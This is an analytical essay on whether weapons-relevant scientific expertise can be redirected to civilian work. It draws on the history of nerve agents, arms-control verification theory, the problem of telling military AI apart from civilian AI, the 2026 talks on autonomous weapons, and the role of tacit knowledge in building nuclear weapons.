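# Dual-Use Scientific Knowledge in Arms Control: Can Expertise Be Redirected Away from Weapons?

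## What dual-use knowledge is and what it means to redirect expertise

Dual-use knowledge is knowledge that serves both weapons and peaceful purposes. Nuclear physics underlies both power stations and bombs, and the microbiology behind vaccines is also relevant to biological weapons. Since 1945 governments have tried several ways of keeping such knowledge out of weapons programmes, especially those for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, known as weapons of mass destruction (WMD). One approach is redirection, which means moving people with weapons-relevant skills into civilian work and keeping them there. Another is restriction, which means limiting who can obtain, publish, teach or produce certain knowledge. How far redirection can succeed, and how much help it needs from restriction, varies by field.

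### From insecticides to nerve agents

In the mid-1930s Gerhard Schrader, a chemist at the German company IG Farben, was looking for a synthetic insecticide cheaper than nicotine, as Cotton recounts in *Nerve gas*. On 23 December 1936 he obtained a liquid that killed all the leaf lice in his test, even in very dilute solution. A small spill in the laboratory then dimmed his eyesight, and he and his assistant had to stop work for three weeks. The compound, later named tabun, was far too poisonous to sell to farmers.

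A Reich ordinance of 1935 obliged IG Farben to report Schrader's discovery of tabun to the War Office, according to the review *Organophosphate Chemical Nerve Agents, Oxidative Stress, and NADPH Oxidase Inhibitors*. The army summoned Schrader to Berlin for a demonstration and then gave him a well-equipped laboratory at Elberfeld, according to Lockwood's book on insects as weapons of war. In 1938 he found a second and more toxic agent, sarin. The German High Command ordered a tabun factory in 1939, and it began operating in 1942, according to von Hippel's 2022 article on Churchill and chemical warfare. Germany never used either agent in the war. Schrader did not have to retrain to work for the army, since he went on studying the same family of compounds.

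After the war, British intelligence tried to recruit Schrader for chemical weapons work, but he turned the offer down and went back to plant protection at the company Bayer. The Collaborative on Health and the Environment's profile *Gerhard Schrader* quotes him as saying, "I should like to assist in improving nutrition, but not in inflicting new wounds." According to Hansard (1960), the record of British parliamentary debates, the MP Frank Allaun told the House of Commons in 1960 that Schrader was leading nerve gas research at Bayer, and the Foreign Secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, said he had no evidence of this. To people outside the factory, the work could plausibly have been either plant protection or nerve gas research.

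In Britain, too, chemists at a subsidiary of the chemical company ICI developed a pesticide, amiton, that proved too toxic to keep on sale. Researchers at Porton Down, the British chemical weapons centre, took up the work and arrived at the nerve agent VX, Cotton writes. Weapons expertise also served civilian production. Between 1955 and 1958, a government chemical weapons establishment at Nancekuke made amiton for ICI under an ordinary commercial contract. According to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1994), Nancekuke had spare capacity after Britain decided to abandon offensive weapons work, and its staff had gained the necessary expertise from that work.

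### Knowledge and goods

Lawyers and ethicists define "dual use" differently. The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2021/1700* (2021), which guides universities through export controls, repeats the EU's legal definition that dual-use items, including software and technology, are those that can serve both civil and military purposes. Officials classify an item by its technical characteristics, regardless of the buyer's intentions. Harris (2016), in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, contrasts this approach with definitions based on the user and the context. She gives the example of a 2004 report from the US National Academy of Sciences, which described the dilemma in biology as one in which the same technologies can serve human betterment or bioterrorism. The Conversation's *Defining dual use research* describes the second approach, which distinguishes good uses from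 bad ones, as the more common today.

The choice affects who counts as redirected. A biologist who leaves a weapons programme for a military vaccine laboratory still works for the armed forces, although most people would call vaccines a good use of biology. Redirection depends on whether the work contributes to weapons, so this biologist counts as redirected, at least for as long as the laboratory really makes vaccines.

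Dual-use knowledge is distinct from dual-use goods. *A Note on the Definition of "Dual Use"* (Forge, 2009) distinguishes research, technology (the knowledge of how to make something or run a process) and artefacts (the physical things that result). Ammonium nitrate is a dual-use artefact because farmers use it as fertiliser and bombers have used it in improvised explosives, and some countries regulate its sale for that reason. But Forge sees no point in restricting the knowledge of how to make it, because that knowledge is so widely available. Controlling a substance is therefore a separate decision from controlling the science behind it, and one can make sense without the other.

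Knowledge is also harder to get back than equipment, which a state can lend abroad and have returned. Forge points out that a government that fails to stop one shipment of a chemical can still stop the next, but it can't take back knowledge of how to make a weapon once that knowledge has spread. The European Commission adds that a buyer who obtains a controlled machine may manage to copy parts of it, while a buyer who obtains the technology to produce the machine can make as many as they like.

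Any definition of this kind risks being too broad. Nearly every tool or finding has some conceivable military use, and Forge argues that including everything that could possibly cause harm would make the category unmanageably large. He proposes counting something as dual use only if there is a high enough risk that someone will use it to design or produce a weapon, or a great enough threat that someone will use it in an improvised one. Both the risk and the threat depend on time and place. A Norwegian prosecution illustrates the problem with officials relying on a list instead. In 2019 police arrested a professor who had given four Iranian doctoral candidates access to a scanning electron microscope, a standard laboratory instrument, without an export licence. A district court sentenced him to eight months in prison. A higher court acquitted him because the law exempts basic research and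 knowledge already in the public domain, but by then the case had ended his academic career, according to Håvard Rustad Markussen's essay *How Dual Use Puts Research Under the Microscope* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2025).

Forge's definition is too narrow for discussing redirection. He requires that weapons not be an item's primary purpose, and he sets aside as "reverse dual use" anything developed for weapons and later put to good use. But most of the people whom governments have tried to redirect learned their skills by building weapons, and the hope is that those skills also have civilian uses. A wider definition is therefore more useful here, one that counts knowledge as dual-use whichever purpose came first.

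### Where the knowledge sits

Knowledge relevant to weapons exists in people, documents and, now, AI models. Explicit knowledge is knowledge that people can pass on in documents or files. Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain through practice and that written instructions do not fully convey.

Export controls reflect roughly the same distinction. Montiel (2025), in *Intangible Threats*, explains that they cover technical data, such as blueprints and manuals, and technical assistance, such as training and working knowledge. He asks readers whether they could build an intercontinental ballistic missile from blueprints. Most could not, because they would lack the expertise, infrastructure and materials, though Montiel thinks those gaps are closing.

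A document holds only explicit knowledge, and anyone with a copy can make another. A person also holds tacit knowledge, and can teach, emigrate, retire or change jobs. A foundation model, a large AI model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, is harder to classify. It absorbs much of the explicit knowledge in its training text, and its developers can copy it like any other file, but it can also answer follow-up questions and help a user find a mistake, which a manual cannot do. How much tacit knowledge this help can replace is an empirical question, and the answer may change as models improve.

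### Four policies and what each can remove

Governments have broadly four ways to keep knowledge out of weapons: redirect experts to other work, restrict access to the knowledge, monitor how people use it, or use force to destroy facilities or kill experts.

Redirection takes working hours away from weapons and, where the worry is that unpaid specialists will sell what they know, also removes a motive to sell. The scientists still keep their knowledge. Agahi (2026) notes in *You can destroy a facility. What about knowledge?* that nobody expected former Soviet weapons scientists to forget anything when programmes paid them to do civilian research. Schrader likewise arrived at Bayer with everything he had learned at Elberfeld. Redirecting a scientist also leaves the scientist's old reports, and any AI model trained on the relevant literature, unchanged.

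Restriction works mainly on people who do not yet have the knowledge. It includes secrecy rules, export licences, limits on publishing and teaching, and filtering the text used to train AI models. These measures can slow the spread of a method to new readers. They cannot make trained specialists forget what they know, but they can forbid them to share it. Under EU rules, for example, describing controlled technology over the telephone to someone outside the EU counts as an export. Restriction does very little to contain a method that thousands of people have already read.

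Destruction removes equipment and material, which may take years to replace, and killing an expert removes whatever skill that person had not yet passed on. Discussing the killing of Iranian nuclear scientists in 2025, Agahi argues that such attacks can slow the technical work but do not remove the scientific system that trained the victims. A factory may also be used again after its owner loses it. According to Lockwood, the Soviet army captured the German tabun plant in 1945, took it apart and rebuilt it on the Volga, where it was running again a year later.

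Monitoring shows whether people and facilities are doing what their government declares. It removes nothing by itself, but it gives other states time to respond and would-be violators a reason to hesitate. This works only if outsiders can identify violators and act against them. In his preface to Harris's volume, Robert Rosner judges that investigators can trace nuclear materials to their source to a limited degree, that tracing is far more complex in biology, and that it may be practically impossible in information technology. Knowledge is hard to monitor in any case, because a transfer of expertise involves no shipment to inspect at a border and, as Montiel notes, needs to happen only once.

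Governments combine these policies, and one can undermine another. Strikes on nuclear sites can drive out the inspectors who were monitoring them. Restriction can close the civilian posts that redirection needs. Markussen reports that the Norwegian research centre NORCE has stopped all hiring from Russia, Iran, China and other listed countries on security grounds. A weapons scientist from one of those countries could not take a civilian job at NORCE.

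### The case for redirection as seven premises

Redirection means giving weapons scientists something better to do. For this to reduce proliferation (the spread of weapons, or the means to make them, to states or groups that lack them), at least the following conditions seem necessary.

1. *Outsiders can tell weapons work apart from civilian work.* Whoever pays for redirection has to know what they are paying for. The exchange about Schrader in the House of Commons was a dispute over exactly this.

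2. *The scarce ingredient is in people.* If a state could build the weapon from documents, purchased equipment or an AI model's advice, then moving its specialists, or keeping specialists away from it, would change little.

3. *Those people will accept civilian work and leave weapons work.* This has two parts. A scientist might take the civilian salary and keep the old job, or might refuse the civilian offer because weapons work pays better, carries more prestige or seems a patriotic duty.

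4. *Their government and circumstances let the change last.* Schrader could refuse the British because he had somewhere else to go. Few scientists can refuse a government that orders them back, and civilian posts disappear when the funding does.

5. *Civilian work does not keep the weapons skill in reserve.* The more closely the new job resembles the old one, the easier it is to fill and the better it preserves the ability to return. Nancekuke's chemists stayed in practice with toxic compounds while making a pesticide.

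6. *Others cannot easily get the knowledge elsewhere.* A state that loses access to one group of experts may hire another, train its own or find what it needs in print. This is the premise that most often brings restriction into the argument.

7. *The cost to useful science is bearable.* Redirection uses money and talent that could go to other research, and the restrictions that accompany it can obstruct work with no connection to weapons, as the Norwegian professor discovered.

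This list is a reconstruction, since the people who set up redirection programmes did not argue from numbered premises. The *ISTC Fact Sheet* of 1992 announced a centre in Moscow that would limit proliferation by offering weapons specialists non-military research during the transition to a market economy. That plan makes sense only if someone can recognise non-military research, the specialists are what a foreign weapons programme would lack, and they would take the offer. The reference to a transition implies that the danger would pass once the economy recovered. The last three premises are less visible in the plan, but without them the centre might have succeeded on its own terms and still made little difference to who acquired weapons, or made a difference with drawbacks that outweighed the benefit.

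Most of the premises are matters of degree, and they can hold in one field, or for one group of scientists, and fail in another, so the failure of one does not necessarily defeat the whole argument. If the sixth fails for large states, which can train all the experts they need, redirection may still keep help away from a small state or a terrorist group that cannot. If the fourth fails and the government calls its scientists back after ten years, the programme has still kept them out of weapons work for that time, which may or may not have been worth the money. If the fifth fails and civilian work preserves the old skills, redirection can still lengthen the time between a decision to build a weapon and the finished weapon, though monitoring is needed to make that time useful.

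The case for redirection depends on some of these premises more than others. If the second premise failed completely in some field, so that written instructions and purchased equipment were enough to make a weapon, redirecting experts in that field would achieve almost nothing, and arms control would have to rely on restricting the instructions and equipment instead. The first premise affects nearly all the others, because without some way of recognising weapons work, nobody can check whether scientists have left it or gone back to it. Even so, that premise might fail only in part. Early research on a toxic compound can look the same whether it is meant for a pesticide or a weapon, but filling shells with the compound is recognisable as weapons work.

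## Can weapons work be told apart from civilian work?

Outsiders can recognise weapons work much earlier in some technologies than in others. *Dual Use Deception* (2023), by the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe, is the most systematic attempt to explain why. It is about treaties between states, but anyone who pays a weapons scientist to do something else faces much the same problem as a treaty inspector.

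Vaynman and Volpe treat dual use as a matter of degree. They measure a technology's distinguishability (how easily an observer can tell its military use from its civilian use) and its integration (how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use it).

### Catching cheats and keeping secrets

A state that signs an arms control treaty wants to catch the other side cheating without giving away its own secrets. Low distinguishability makes cheating harder to catch. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by four attributes:

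- Physical form. A battleship has heavy armour and large guns that a cargo ship lacks, but many biological agents are microscopic.
- Development path. Some technologies need the same equipment and manufacturing methods for both uses, while others need separate production lines that are costly to switch.
- Deployment. In the 1970s civilian rockets stood on open launch pads at well-known sites, while military missiles sat in isolated underground silos.
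- Speed of conversion. The longer it takes to turn a civilian asset into a weapon, the more time other states have to notice.

When these attributes conflict for a technology, Vaynman and Volpe use their judgement to weigh them and give it an overall score of high or low.

Integration affects what an inspection reveals. It depends on the range of a technology's uses and the marginal cost of one more unit, since cheap technologies spread. Suppose two states agree to limit armed drones. Inspectors would have to visit civilian drone factories to check that nobody was secretly arming the products. While there, they could learn how the host country would produce other military drones in wartime, and perhaps how its companies design power systems for commercial ones. By contrast, an inspector at a nuclear power station learns very little about the host's tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe score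 military and civilian integration separately because some technologies are widespread in only one sector. Armies everywhere use artillery, for example, but its main civilian use is avalanche control.

Combining the two dimensions gives four situations:

| | Easy to tell military from civilian use | Hard to tell military from civilian use |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Permissive zone: technology itself puts few obstacles in the way of a treaty | Detection constraint: a treaty needs intrusive inspections, and states can tolerate them |
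| **Many uses** | Disclosure constraint: states rely on their own intelligence or restrict what inspectors may see | Dead zone: a treaty needs intrusive inspections, and states refuse them |

In the dead zone, more inspection would help to detect violations but would also expose more secrets, and cutting back inspection to protect those secrets would leave violations hidden.

### What the coding can prove

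Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on every technology that states have used as a weapon or weapon platform since the industrial revolution. They counted 24, and split five of them into two cases each because the technology had changed enough over time, for a total of 29 cases. For each case they wrote a short history, scored the technology on both dimensions, recorded whether states had negotiated or signed limits, and judged how well the outcome fitted the theory.

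Only two cases fell in the permissive zone: long-range rockets after 1970 and space technology before 1970. Both produced agreements. Five cases fell in the dead zone: cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, space technology since 1970 and biotechnology since 1953. They produced only one agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system. Three of the six cases with a detection constraint (nuclear, chemical and early biological technology) produced agreements, which were either narrow in scope or backed by intrusive inspection. Talks on early long-range rockets failed, and states reached no agreements on hypersonic vehicles or on firearms before 1840.

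The remaining 16 cases, mostly conventional arms such as warships, aircraft and artillery, had a disclosure constraint. States agreed to limit these arms but avoided or restricted inspections. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 did not provide for inspections, because foreign intelligence services could recognise a warship under construction.

Vaynman and Volpe judge that 23 of the 29 cases strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately, five are neutral and none contradicts it. There are reasons to discount that score somewhat. The same two researchers scored the technologies and judged the outcomes, and they already knew how the history had turned out. Some of their predictions also fit opposite outcomes. Where detection is the only obstacle, they call it "severe but surmountable", and they count both the success of nuclear inspections and the failure of the early missile talks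 as strong support. The cases are not fully independent, since a single treaty can supply evidence for several kinds of conventional weapon. They also count motor vehicles as strong support, even though the table records only that no agreements exist. If governments had little wish to limit lorries, the absence of a treaty on them is weak evidence about inspection.

Vaynman and Volpe explain in an online appendix that they left out components, enabling technologies, logistics and means of production. They roughly scored 12 excluded examples, and ten of them, including semiconductors, industrial manufacturing and high-performance computers, would have landed in the dead zone. No treaty limits any of these, so including them would have made the theory look even better, but they suspect that states had little to gain from limiting them anyway. The exclusion is reasonable, but it means that the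 data set covers finished weapons and omits the technologies closest to general know-how.

This kind of coding can show that a pattern is consistent across many weapons, but not, by itself, that technology caused it. Vaynman and Volpe accept that power and politics matter too. The better evidence comes from the technologies that moved from one part of the table to another while the same governments were negotiating over them.

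### Missiles, satellites and nuclear plants

In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. American intelligence had already found the main Soviet space launch facilities, but according to a 1962 estimate, the civilian and military programmes used the same boosters and launch sites. The Americans therefore wanted extensive inspections of both programmes. The Soviets refused, and the talks failed.

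By the early 1970s, space launchers and missiles had become more distinct. Space launchers grew larger, kept their liquid fuel and flew from well-known sites, while missiles went into hardened silos. A 1971 American estimate easily distinguished them. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed to limit long-range missiles in the SALT negotiations. Other scholars credit better spy satellites for this. Vaynman and Volpe reply that the 1971 estimate attributes the change to what the Soviets were building, because harder space missions had required separate boosters and launch facilities. Both probably helped, and the archival evidence makes it hard to dismiss the growing differences between the rockets.

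Civilian space technology, by contrast, became harder to tell apart from weapons. Early satellites did only a few things, and American officials were confident that they could spot a bomb in orbit, so the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 needed no inspections. In the 1970s crewed spaceflight turned towards space stations and other civilian craft that could carry out many kinds of rendezvous in orbit. Potential military uses became harder to spot, because a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. During talks on banning anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, the Soviets repeatedly asked to put the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned systems, and the Americans struggled to find a way to prove it was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify and that inspections might expose secrets at "unacceptable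 risk". Another round of talks failed between 1987 and 1989, just as the same two governments were accepting highly intrusive inspections of intermediate-range missiles. Since the politics were the same in both negotiations, this comparison is probably the best evidence that the technology itself matters.

The rocket case is encouraging for redirection, but only the rockets became distinguishable, not the expertise behind them. An engineer who moved from missiles to space launchers in 1972 could apply much of the same knowledge of engines and guidance, and an observer could verify the move only by seeing which product the engineer now worked on.

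In nuclear technology, the civilian and military products themselves are hard to tell apart. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb, and reprocessing spent fuel yields plutonium whatever the operator's intentions. An American intelligence estimate of 1963 called the plutonium route "a well-marked trail" whose early stages looked almost entirely peaceful. Civilian and weapons work diverge only at the last step, when someone turns the material into a weapon. A country with an advanced civilian programme therefore comes close to being able to build a bomb without breaking any rule, which is known as latency.

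States dealt with this through inspection. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 bans weapons but leaves enrichment and reprocessing legal, provided the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can check what happens to the material. An American official explained in 1967 that intelligence could often locate a nuclear facility, but an inspector was usually needed to find out what went on inside. States could accept inspection because nuclear technology has so few other uses. West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but only those about nuclear technology, and they saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that they were not building a bomb.

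Nuclear weapons work can be told apart from civilian nuclear work with effort. An inspector can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment, which gives the funder of a redirection programme firmer evidence than a scientist's word. But design calculations leave no material to weigh, and a former weapons designer could continue them in any office.

### Chemicals, microbes and the general-purpose criterion

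Weapons work is harder to tell apart from civilian work when it involves chemical and biological agents. Governments first banned the use of these weapons, which was easiest to see. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited their use in war but left states free to make them. When later negotiators wanted to ban the weapons themselves, they had to define what counted as a weapon.

Both resulting treaties rely on the general-purpose criterion, a rule that bans a substance or activity by its purpose instead of by a fixed list. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bars states from developing, producing, stockpiling or otherwise acquiring or retaining biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 treats all toxic chemicals and their precursors as chemical weapons unless their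 owner intends them for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine, research or protection against chemical attack. The types and quantities must also fit that purpose.

The chemical convention has lists, called schedules, that determine which chemicals states must declare and which plants inspectors routinely visit. Amiton, the pesticide that led to VX, is on one of them. But a compound on no list is still a chemical weapon if someone makes it to poison people.

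A ban on listed chemicals would have gone out of date quickly. A 1935 list would have missed tabun, which Schrader made in 1936. Such a ban would also have covered too much, because some ordinary industrial chemicals have served as weapons. Phosgene killed many soldiers in the First World War, and manufacturers now use it to make plastics.

Banning knowledge would have been even worse. A doctor who treats farmworkers for pesticide poisoning needs to understand how nerve agents act on the body, and a vaccine developer needs to know how a pathogen causes disease. Both conventions commit their members to facilitate the exchange of scientific information for peaceful purposes. They prohibit member states from developing the weapons or helping others acquire them, but they do not limit what scientists may know.

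Judging work by its purpose suits redirection well. A nerve agent chemist can take his knowledge to a pesticide company without either him or his new employer breaking a rule. But inspectors cannot observe purpose directly, so they have to infer it from circumstances, mainly the types and quantities of material, the equipment and any sign of munitions. Several tonnes of sarin have no medical or protective use, while a few grams might be for testing gas masks. Quantity is a poorer guide in biology, because a laboratory can grow a large batch from a tiny sample. A biologist who leaves a weapons programme for a military vaccine laboratory may well keep the same pathogen there, which the Biological Weapons Convention permits as long as the purpose is protective.

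That difference may help to explain why Vaynman and Volpe put chemical technology and modern biotechnology in different categories despite giving them identical scores. They rate both as hard to distinguish, rare in the armed forces and widespread in the civilian economy, but place chemistry among the cases with a detection constraint and biotechnology in the dead zone. The chemical convention has an intrusive inspection system, although companies pressed for limits on it to protect trade secrets, while the biological convention has no verification system. The table's two dimensions alone cannot account for these differences. How much an inspector can learn from a sample or a storage tank seems to matter as well.

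### The stages at which AI could be sorted

Vaynman and Volpe's data did not include AI, but they predicted that it would fall in the dead zone. Any sign of a system's military purpose would probably be hidden in its code, and states would refuse to show the code because the same algorithms would run many other systems. Their concern is armies adopting AI, which is separate from the danger that an individual might use a chatbot to make a weapon.

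In *The GPT Dilemma*, Hickey (2024), an OpenAI employee, accepts this framework and applies it to separate stages of a foundation model's development. Hickey argues that distinguishability changes between stages, so an observer who can learn nothing at one stage might learn something at another.

The process begins with data, algorithms and computing power. Hickey rates distinguishability as low for data, very low for algorithms and low to medium for computing power. Training a leading model takes so much electricity and cooling that satellites and sensors might detect it. The most advanced chips also depend on lithography machines that only one company, ASML, can make, which gives governments something to track. These methods could show that a country is training a large model, but not what the model is for. The data can reveal more. Developers first train a model on a huge general collection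 and then fine-tune it on a smaller, specialised one, and a fine-tuning set full of satellite images of missile launchers would strongly suggest a military purpose. But fine-tuning takes little computing power, and it could turn a civilian model into a military one within about a month, so the model scores poorly on speed of conversion.

Inspecting a trained model helps less as the model becomes more capable, because abilities such as long-term planning are useful to both a general staff and a shipping company. Hickey considers it "in principle very difficult" to sort the abilities of a general-purpose model into military and civilian ones. Developers can run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, and governments could share the results. An evaluation might show that a model can find missile launchers in photographs, but not whether anyone has used it for that purpose.

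The next stage is the application, meaning the model together with its software, hardware and users. Hickey writes that whether a system is civilian or military depends on who uses it. Software can change hands or purposes with little outward sign. Hardware is the easiest part of the chain to tell apart, because a missile launcher is recognisable whatever program runs on it. A state can also signal restraint by choosing hardware with physical limits. Hickey's example is Aegis, an American missile defence system that can stop short- and medium-range missiles but does poorly against longer-range ones, so the United States could deploy it against Iran without greatly threatening Russia's forces.

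At deployment, Hickey uses a ratio to measure how far civilian progress carries over into military strength. If civilian capabilities improve by *x* per cent and military capabilities improve by *y* per cent as a result, the ratio is *y*/*x*. At 0.1, a rival could watch a country's AI companies advance without much alarm, but near 1, every civilian advance would also be a military one and the distinction would lose most of its meaning. Hickey judged the ratio to be low in 2024, since armed forces had barely begun to integrate foundation models, and expected it to rise as the models became more reliable.

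*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes the gap between civilian and military AI as unusually small. It lists more than twenty military systems with AI or unmanned capabilities, many already in service. These range from drones used in Ukraine to command software, and include language models adapted for military use in the United States and China.

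Simmons-Edler and colleagues would classify systems by their behaviour rather than their underlying technology. A military system would need extra oversight if it cannot function without machine learning that brings specific risks, such as misidentifying targets in unfamiliar terrain, and if that machine learning contributes to decisions about lethal force, whether or not a human supervises. Software that recommends targets to a commander would qualify, but a hospital's image classifier would not, even if it had the same architecture. Like the general-purpose criterion, this approach applies to what people do with a technique, not to the technique itself. It also has the same weakness, because someone has to get close enough to the system to see what it does.

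Hickey reaches a compatible conclusion. He thinks that limits on weapon platforms are more workable than limits on models, because models are becoming more general. He also proposes that states test each other's models under a digital version of the Open Skies Treaty, which let states fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. He concedes that verification would be a serious problem. Inspectors under the old missile treaties could count missiles and read serial numbers, but they would struggle to confirm which model a weapon was running, because its owner could replace the software after they left. Vaynman and Volpe suggest watching how states behave instead of what they possess, but they admit that this approach catches a violation only after the damage is done.

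### Separating the institutions

If military and civilian AI can't be told apart by examining the technology, another option is to distinguish the places where people work on it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose that universities and companies publicly declare how they will keep civilian AI research independent. The declarations would disclose military funding and affiliations and commit the institution to separating civilian from military staff, models, infrastructure and money. Students and junior researchers would join classified projects only by explicit choice. Review boards could examine a project's military implications, much as existing boards review biosafety and human-subjects research.

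Their reasons are partly about academic freedom. They fear that governments unable to tell civilian from military AI will restrict all of it by limiting publication and researchers' travel. They also point out that under the laws of war, a civilian object can become a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action. It is unclear how this applies to a university data centre that trains models for an army, or to the people who work there.

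Under Vaynman and Volpe's theory, such boundaries could help arms control as well as protect researchers. Military and civilian rockets became easier to tell apart when the two programmes stopped sharing boosters and launch sites. If military and civilian AI used separate data centres and staff, observers could use that separation to tell them apart, and a state could admit inspectors to the civilian side with less fear of exposing its military secrets. That might move at least part of AI out of the dead zone.

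The rocket programmes separated, however, because their missions required different machines, and AI is under no equally strong pressure to separate. Hickey expects civilian and military models to remain most alike in scientific and engineering research, which is also where states are least willing to accept limits. A trained model is a small file, and one with openly published weights can pass from a civilian laboratory to an army without any staff moving with it. The declarations would be voluntary, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that many institutions have quietly abandoned earlier ones. Company policies on military work have been similarly changeable. Governments may also see separation as a disadvantage. China's policy of civil-military fusion aims to bring the two sectors together, and an American defence agency has proposed putting military AI research centres inside universities.

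Two parts of the proposal are also in tension. Simmons-Edler and colleagues want civilian researchers to keep their distance from military programmes, but they also want AI experts to help armed forces test weapons and write standards for them, because the armed forces lack the expertise. Both may be sensible, but a researcher who shows an army why its targeting system fails in the desert has also helped the army improve it, and a review board would have to decide whether that counts as weapons work.

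Simmons-Edler and colleagues also describe two camps that reject their wider approach. Some defence officials hold that existing rules on autonomous weapons, such as the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, already cover AI. Humanitarian campaigners would rather ban autonomous weapons whether or not they use AI. Both camps would regulate the weapon, so neither would need to decide which AI research is civilian.

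### What governments agreed in November 2026

Governments have so far taken the same approach. On 21 November 2026, the 128 states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to spend the next two years on the "elaboration" of an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). Some states had objected to the word "negotiate". About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, and the agreement leaves open whether the eventual rules will be binding (Chronicle.lu, *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028*, 2026). Because the decision required consensus, any opponent could have blocked a stronger agreement.

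The agreement therefore contains no rules yet, about uses or about knowledge, but its direction is fairly clear. The conference president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that the coming work should establish which weapons humanitarian law can forbid and which it can only regulate. A December 2025 draft by the government experts who did the preparatory work, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), similarly characterised a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026, as EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) notes. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the text was incomplete but good enough to start negotiations.

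A definition like the one in the draft describes what a finished system does. It ignores how the designers learned to build it, and it doesn't cover a researcher who works on image recognition. It also excludes a model that only advises a commander, which Simmons-Edler and colleagues would have included. They also report a criticism that the very similar American definition could cover naval mines and heat-seeking missiles, neither of which needs modern AI. A treaty with such a definition might eventually restrict some weapons and how armies use them, but it would not help a government or a charity decide whether a particular AI researcher does military work.

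### Classifying a device and classifying a skill

An export control officer can compare a microscope's resolution or a chip's performance with a control list. The answer may be foolish, as in the Norwegian case, but two officers will usually reach the same one. A person's skill has no specification to check, and it stays the same whether it is used for weapons or civilian work.

Vaynman and Volpe designed their four attributes for weapons, but they can also be applied to skills. Weapons expertise has no visible form. Its development path is largely the same as the civilian one, since a future weapons scientist usually takes the same degree and spends the same years in a laboratory as everyone else in the field. Conversion can be as fast as a change of employer. An observer can see only deployment, meaning where someone works and on what. Many of these skills also have a wide range of uses.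 Hickey observes that labour goes into all three inputs of a foundation model, so an engineer's working day may contribute to the data, algorithms and computing power for products that do not yet exist. On this reading, a general skill such as chemistry or programming belongs in the dead zone, even where the weapon it could produce does not. A few narrower skills, such as designing the explosive parts of a nuclear warhead, are easier to recognise.

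Inspectors have struggled to tell military from civilian production even when they could examine the machines. After the First World War, the Allies sent inspectors to Germany to stop its factories from making arms, but many of the country's 7,000 factories could produce both military and commercial goods. Vaynman and Volpe cite the historian Richard Shuster, who found that the inspectors were told to separate general-purpose machinery from machinery built especially for war. In practice, many machines could do both kinds of work, and the company Rhein-Metall managed to produce artillery under cover of railway work. The inspectors also had no way to examine what the machines' operators knew how to make.

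Redirection requires someone to check a scientist's job, which has a location, a budget, materials and results, rather than classify the scientist's skills. A funder is in some ways better placed to do this than a treaty inspector, because it can require the scientist to publish, open the laboratory to visitors and account for supplies as a condition of payment. The host government still has to let the visitors in, and the funder can monitor only the hours and rooms it pays for. A biologist might spend the morning on vaccines in a laboratory open to foreign visitors and the afternoon in another building that none of them has ever entered.

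## How much of a weapon is in the heads of experts?

The second premise is that the scarce ingredient of a weapon is knowledge in people's heads, most of it tacit. How much of this knowledge a programme needs depends on the weapon and changes over time. AI models can now do some of the work that used to take a specialist.

### Whether nuclear weapons could be uninvented

People often say that nobody can uninvent the atomic bomb, because the physics behind it is public. The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that this is only partly true. Their argument has four steps:

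1. Designing and building nuclear weapons takes tacit knowledge as well as explicit knowledge.
2. People acquire tacit knowledge by doing the work alongside others who have done it, so documents cannot fully transfer it.
3. If design stops and no new generation learns from the old one, the knowledge disappears as the designers retire and die.
4. A state that wanted the weapons again would have to reinvent part of what it once knew.

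Nuclear weapons would then be uninvented "in an important (though qualified) sense". *Learning to build the bomb*, in Physics Today, quotes MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition of tacit knowledge, which covers both knowledge that nobody has yet put into words and knowledge that perhaps nobody can. The difference matters because someone might later write down or film the first sort.

MacKenzie and Spinardi draw some of their evidence from the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Its physicists expected the hard part to be producing enough plutonium or enriched uranium. In The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi recount that Eugene Wigner advised his fellow physicist Edward Teller to stay away from the new laboratory at Los Alamos because the design work there would present no real challenge. The laboratory eventually employed several thousand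 people, many of whom worked on engineering problems that the physicists had expected to be easier.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed designers from the American weapons laboratories, who stressed judgement. A designer had to decide whether a computer simulation had left out something important, and learned to do so over several years, partly by comparing predictions with the results of nuclear tests. The way the bomb spread seems to support their view. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, but the Soviets did not test their copy until 1949. Britain, some of whose scientists had worked at Los Alamos, did not test a bomb until 1952.

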